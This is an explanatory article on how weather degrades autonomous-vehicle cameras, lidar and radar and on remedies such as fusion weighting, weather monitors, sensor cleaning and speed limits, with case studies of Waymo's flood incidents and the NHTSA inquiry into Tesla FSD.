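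Gain correction also can't recover what the sensor never recorded. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets* (Morales and Habibi, 2025) simulates a camera leaving a tunnel by multiplying brightness by up to 4. At a factor of 4, every pixel above 63 becomes 255, the maximum, and dividing by 4 turns all of them into the same grey. The paper simulates entering a tunnel by dividing brightness by up to 4, which leaves about 64 of the 256 levels. A real camera adjusts its exposure within a frame or two, so a software correction would have to be faster to be useful.

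Radar has a similar limit. Multiplying a weakened echo also multiplies the noise around it, so a pedestrian hidden in the noise stays hidden.

### Ratios of features

If the same factor scales two features, dividing one by the other cancels it, so engineers don't need to estimate its size. Suppose they replace the braking classifier's score with the ratio of speed to distance, v/d, and brake when it exceeds 0.286 per second, which means a time to collision under 3.5 seconds. At 10 m/s, the car then brakes at distances under 35 m, the same limit as before.

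| Distortion | v | d | v/d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m/s | 30 m | 0.333 | Brake |
| Both × 1.2 | 12 m/s | 36 m | 0.333 | Brake |
| Distance × 1.2 | 10 m/s | 36 m | 0.278 | Do not brake |
| Speed × 0.8 | 8 m/s | 30 m | 0.267 | Do not brake |
| Distance × 1.1, speed × 0.9 | 9 m/s | 33 m | 0.273 | Do not brake |

Scaling speed and distance by separate factors multiplies the speed-to-distance ratio by the speed factor divided by the distance factor, so the factors cancel only if they are equal. Using the ratio therefore helps when the software calculates speed from the same distance measurements, but not when distance comes from a camera and speed comes from radar.

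The gain is small for this classifier because only extreme common factors flip its decision. The ratio also removes the 5 m margin, so a stationary car would release its brakes with a person right in front of it. Engineers who use the ratio need a second rule for short distances, such as braking for anyone within 5 m.

The same is true of contrast features, which divide the difference between two brightness values by their sum. The division cancels a change in gain, but not the effect of the light that haze adds to both values.

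### Training on distorted data

When engineers know only the range of the scaling factor, they can multiply the training features by random factors from that range and retrain the classifier with the original labels, or with new labels for ice.

With a single distance feature, retraining can do little more than move the threshold, because the classifier has no input that shows whether a reading of 36 m is accurate or 20% too long. In the 500-scene test, braking was correct for pedestrians nearer than 33 m. To avoid missing any of them when distances read 20% too long, the classifier has to brake for any reading below 39.6 m. Raising the intercept from 1 to 1.92 achieves this at 10 m/s. The change eliminates the 38 misses at a factor of 1.2 but increases the number of needless stops in clear weather from 20 to 66.

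Ordinary training weights both errors equally, so it would probably leave the threshold near 33 m. Engineers who want the safer threshold have to give missed pedestrians more weight.

Image classifiers have more to gain from weather training, since an image contains many cues and some remain usable in bad weather. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measured the gain for detectors that find the coloured cones beside a racetrack. They added synthetic weather to each of 100 test images in steps of 2.5% of the maximum intensity, then averaged the intensities at which the detection first changed. The table compares a detector without weather training to the best of three versions with it.

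| Condition | No weather training | Best trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven conditions | 83.9% | 89.6% |
| Sun flare | 65% | 92.5% |
| Excess brightness | 86.7% | 100% |
| Snow | 72.4% | 69.7% |

The classifier improved by only 2 to 5 percentage points in rain and darkness. The first round of weather training gave the best average. Two further rounds, one with more synthetic weather and one with natural images of bad weather, lowered it slightly.

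Pettersen and Zhu interpret this as diminishing returns, and the result for snow as possible forgetting, where a network loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data. The evidence for forgetting is weak. In their tests of four general-purpose detectors, the intensity at which snow first caused a failure varied between images with a standard deviation of around 20 points. If the cone detectors vary as much, an average over 100 images is uncertain by about 2 points, so a drop of 2.7 points could be due to chance. The simulated snow also looks faulty, because the confidence of all four general-purpose detectors fell sharply at the first step and then recovered as the snow got heavier.

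The first round of training also added images of orange cones, which had been scarce, so the weather training may not account for all of the gain. The gain was also measured only on synthetic weather.

The choice of detector made a larger difference. Among the general-purpose detectors, Faster R-CNN withstood 71.9% of the maximum intensity on average, while the other three withstood between 39.6% and 43.5%. Faster R-CNN is in a family of detectors that trade speed for accuracy, so a vehicle may not be able to run it fast enough.

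A cautious way to train the classifier is to mix a modest share of distorted examples into the clean ones, as Hahner and colleagues did by adding simulated snow to one recording in ten. After each round of training, engineers should test the classifier in every condition and keep the last version from before its performance dropped in any of them.

### Giving a degraded sensor less weight

Fusion combines the readings of several sensors. The simplest form is a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. Suppose water on the lens makes the camera overestimate distance by 40%, so a pedestrian at 30 m appears at 42 m, while the radar correctly reads 30 m. Equal weights give 36 m, and the vehicle doesn't brake. A weight of 0.1 for the camera gives 31.2 m, and the braking score is 0.76.

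A common rule makes each weight inversely proportional to the square of the sensor's typical error. A camera with a typical error of 9 m gets a weight of 0.1 when combined with a radar with a typical error of 3 m. The software has to raise its estimate of the camera's error when the weather gets worse, or the weights stay as they were on a dry day.

Neural networks can learn the weights instead. *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds flexible weights to four types of lidar-camera model and reports that this made them more robust to fog, rain, snow and sunlight. *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection with LiDAR and 4D Radar* (Chae, 2024) uses a gate that controls how much information passes between lidar and radar, depending on the weather. *L4DR* (Huang, Xu and colleagues) combines the same two sensors, which bad weather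 affects to different degrees. Aljojo (2026) claims that adaptive weights improved obstacle detection by 18% and reduced false alarms by 23% in adverse conditions.

None of this helps much when the weather affects every sensor in the same way, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest readings. If the camera and radar both overestimate a distance of 30 m by 20%, every choice of weights gives 36 m.

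Random errors cause a milder version of the problem. In the original scene, the vehicle fails to brake about 5% of the time when a single distance reading has a 10% random error. Averaging two sensors with independent errors of that size lowers the failure rate to about 1%, but only to about 4% if the same weather causes both errors and their correlation is 0.8.

Radecki and colleagues found in their 2016 road tests that radar held up best in all weather but often could not detect pedestrians. A vehicle that falls back on radar in heavy snow is therefore better at avoiding trucks than people. They also suggest using sensors to check each other instead of averaging them. For example, software could discard lidar points from exhaust fumes or blowing snow if the camera shows no object there.

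### Monitors for weather and noise

A vehicle must recognise the weather before it can adjust its weights or speed to suit it. Early classifiers only distinguished clear from bad weather in single images. Zhang and colleagues describe how later ones used finer weather classes and lidar. Relying on a single sensor can also limit weather recognition. Albashir, Pernickel and colleagues (2026) report in *LRC-WeatherNet* that one lidar-only classifier often mistook dense fog for snow and light fog for clear weather.

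The paper's own monitor uses camera, lidar and radar. It draws the lidar and radar points onto a top-down map of the 50 by 50 m area in front of the car. One network turns this map into a list of features, and a second network does the same for the camera image. A gate then multiplies each feature by a learned weight between 0 and 1, and a final network picks one of nine classes.

| Input | Accuracy | Time per sample |
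|---|---|---|
| Radar | 27.3% | 3.8 ms |
| Lidar | 56.3% | 3.5 ms |
| Lidar and radar | 61.1% | 4.2 ms |
| Camera | 77.9% | 4.9 ms |
| All three | 86.7% | 7.1 ms |

The monitor is fast enough for a moving car. Its accuracy is 86.7%, compared with about 11% for guessing, but this overstates how useful it is for safety. Only one of the nine classes is rain and two are snow. The others are mostly seasons, such as early fall and late summer, so part of the score comes from telling one dry season from another. The dataset contains no dense fog, sleet, hail or snow at night. The class "rain" also does not distinguish 4 mm/h from 25 mm/h, which a vehicle needs to know to choose its speed.

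The learned weights also need careful interpretation. Albashir and colleagues conclude that the camera dominates in visually clear conditions and that lidar and radar matter more in ambiguous ones, but their two examples show the opposite. In a snowy scene with flat light, the camera got a weight of 0.64 and lidar and radar got 0.35, while in a clear daytime scene the weights were 0.43 and 0.56. This is probably because the gate gives more weight to the sensor that best identifies the season or weather, and a white road is easy to recognise in a picture. A pedestrian detector shouldn't reuse these weights, because a picture that clearly shows snow may be poor for finding people.

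Morales and Habibi estimate the severity of a fault instead of its type. Their 11 categories are noise levels from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, for four camera faults (blur, grain, too much light and too little light) and a combined radar fault. The network picked the exact level for 62.2% of images and 20.8% of radar scans. The overall accuracy of 54.4% mostly reflects the camera results, since there were nearly five times as many images as scans.

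The definition of the radar levels explains some of the difficulty. A level of N% multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 10^(−N/100), so each 10-point increase lowers the ratio by 1 dB, or a factor of 0.79. The network has to detect that change in one sparse scan, to which the simulation also randomly adds up to four false points. Exact accuracy is a harsh measure for such fine steps, because it treats predicting 40% when the true level is 50% as just as wrong as predicting 0% when it is 100%. But the test was easy in another way, because all the noise was synthetic and came from the same routines that produced the training data.

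Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms if bad weather is rare. Suppose it snows during 2% of driving time, and the monitor flags 90% of snowy frames and 5% of the others as snowy. It then raises correct alarms on 1.8% of all frames and false alarms on 4.9%, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are false.

The tester can check a monitor in the same sweep as the classifier by recording the severity at which the monitor first gives an alarm. If the classifier starts to miss pedestrians at a lower severity, the alarm comes too late. A weather monitor also doesn't detect errors unrelated to weather, such as distance readings that are 6% too long on a sunny day.

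### Planning with uncertainty

Robust imitative planning, an older method from 2020, chooses a path without identifying the weather or sensor condition. Several networks trained on the same drives each score a set of candidate paths, and the vehicle takes the path whose lowest score is highest. An extended version treats disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty and requests human help when they disagree. The Shifts dataset, released in 2021, tests such uncertainty estimates. Newer projects such as ROADVIEW also estimate visibility and road grip and adapt the vehicle's speed to the weather.

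Disagreement between networks is a useful warning when the input is unlike anything in the training data, but it is much less useful for scaled features. If a pedestrian is at 30 m and the scaled distance is 36 m, networks trained in clear weather will still agree with each other, because 36 m is an ordinary distance.

### Cleaning, slowing down and stopping

Cleaning is the most direct remedy for a blocked sensor. Radecki and colleagues concluded that cameras need cheap and reliable lens cleaning in any precipitation, and that lidar and radar need it too, but less. In rain of 25 mm/h, for example, drying a wet lidar window raises the echo factor at 30 m from 0.43 to 0.85.

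The cleaner has to clear the window often enough to keep up with the weather. In the earlier example, where wet snow removes 90% of a lidar's power in 8.5 seconds, that means every 2.5 seconds to preserve at least half of the power. A heated radome also has to shed the meltwater, because liquid water blocks radar far more than ice does.

If the sensors still work but only at short range, the vehicle can slow down until it is able to stop within that range. For a detection range D, a reaction time t and a friction coefficient μ, the highest safe speed is

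v = μg · (√(t² + 2D/(μg)) − t)

The table assumes a reaction time of half a second. The last row gives the range of the earlier radar behind a film of pure water.

| Detection range | Dry road, μ = 0.7 | Packed snow, μ = 0.2 | Ice, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 122 km/h | 68 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 47 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 18 m | 46 km/h | 27 km/h | 20 km/h |

Detection range and road friction often fall together in winter. If the range drops from 100 m on a dry road to 18 m on ice, the safe speed falls to a sixth of its original value. Slowing down doesn't help if the detector misses a pedestrian at every distance.

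When conditions fall outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions engineers designed the system to handle, the only remedy left is to take the vehicle off the road. It is better to decide this before the trip begins, because stopping mid-trip can create a new hazard.

### What ROADVIEW achieved

The European project ROADVIEW worked on most of these remedies over four years, with 15 partners in seven countries and a budget of €9.7 million. Its own account, published by CCAM, lists adaptive sensor fusion, a lidar filter, estimates of visibility and road grip, and weather-dependent speed control. Roadside sensors can also send the vehicle data on objects it can't detect.

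Removing false lidar returns brought modest gains, improving object detection by up to 2% and the labelling of individual points by about 5%. Detection may not improve at all in some cases, and the snow filter that Hahner and colleagues tried made their best detector slightly worse. An engineer who adds such a filter should therefore test it together with the detector.

The project tested its technology in a hall in Roding, Germany, that can produce rain of up to 120 mm/h and fog with a visibility of about 7 m. It also released Snowy Scenes, a dataset of more than 22,000 samples recorded in real snow in Finland. Testers can use it to check simulated snow. CCAM gives no figure for how much safer the complete vehicle became.

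### Waymo's winter system and its trouble with floods

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, combines cameras, lidar and radar. The following is the company's own account, from *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car also sends the weather information it gathers to the rest of the fleet in its city. Waymo tests the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and limits when its cars operate based on local conditions.

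The company gives no error rates for any of this. It reports tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. The snow miles are too few to tell us much about rare accidents.

Rain has so far caused Waymo more public trouble than any other weather, mainly because of the water it leaves on the road. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It issued a software update, but later paused service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo paused service in five cities that month. Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September after more software work, which included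 adding the ability to detect floodwater, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had reduced its fleet because of the forecast, and it suspended service at around 11 a.m. At least five cars were stuck by then or soon after, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One of them, carrying a passenger, could not get out of a flooded intersection for half an hour, until remote operators moved it to the right-hand lane.

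A test that only weakened echoes and dimmed images would probably have missed this failure. Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain that day. Even if it had all fallen within six hours, the average would have been below 10 mm/h, less than the 25 mm/h in the table of rain factors, though some bursts were surely heavier. The difficulty was judging where water stood on the road and how deep it was, and scaling a good-weather recording cannot add a flooded street to it.

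Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm, suspending its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected rain and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is the safest use of an operating limit, because the cars never have to find a place to stop in the water. It is also expensive, since the company could not say when service would resume.

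### Winter service at the end of 2026

Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that Waymo opened to the public in Denver in September 2026, with 60 vehicles covering 50 square miles. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions in late November. Its newest vehicle, the Ojai, is supposed to handle bad weather better.

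Waymo largely sets its own operating limits in Denver. Colorado law prevents the city from regulating driverless cars or requiring their data. City staff told a council committee that, for the state permit, the company ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe, and that no public official assessed the claim.

Detroit may provide the first direct comparison between Tesla's and Waymo's approaches. Both companies had robotaxis on its streets by 10 November, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Tesla relies on cameras alone, which lowers the cost of each car.

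### Cameras alone and the US inquiry

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when its cameras were degraded, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. A camera-only car has no lidar or radar to fall back on if glare or fog blinds the forward cameras, so it depends more on this detection than a car that combines data from several types of sensor.

In the tests by Radecki and colleagues, the camera withstood rain and snow better than the lidar did, though it performed worst in darkness and glare. The argument against relying on cameras alone is that a single cause can disable all of them at once.

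On 17 October 2024, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it. The evaluation began with four crashes in poor visibility. By the time NHTSA closed it and moved to the next stage, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto reported that the agency was also checking whether six more were related.

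NHTSA opened that next stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026, according to its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). It must complete the analysis before it can seek a recall. NHTSA will assess whether FSD detects that poor visibility has degraded its performance and warns the driver early enough to respond (NHTSA, 2026). In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for more data on the same failure. The inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and was still under way in mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

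Nine crashes are enough to justify an inquiry but not to compare Tesla with Waymo or with human drivers, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drove in poor visibility. Waymo also faces restrictions, but because of incidents around construction sites and emergency vehicles, which led California to bar its cars from freeways in November 2026.

A tester can measure what NHTSA is asking about on any camera system by lowering the contrast of a recording frame by frame and noting when the warning appears and when the detector first loses the vehicle ahead. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over travels 75 m before braking, so a warning that appears when the detector loses the vehicle is too late.
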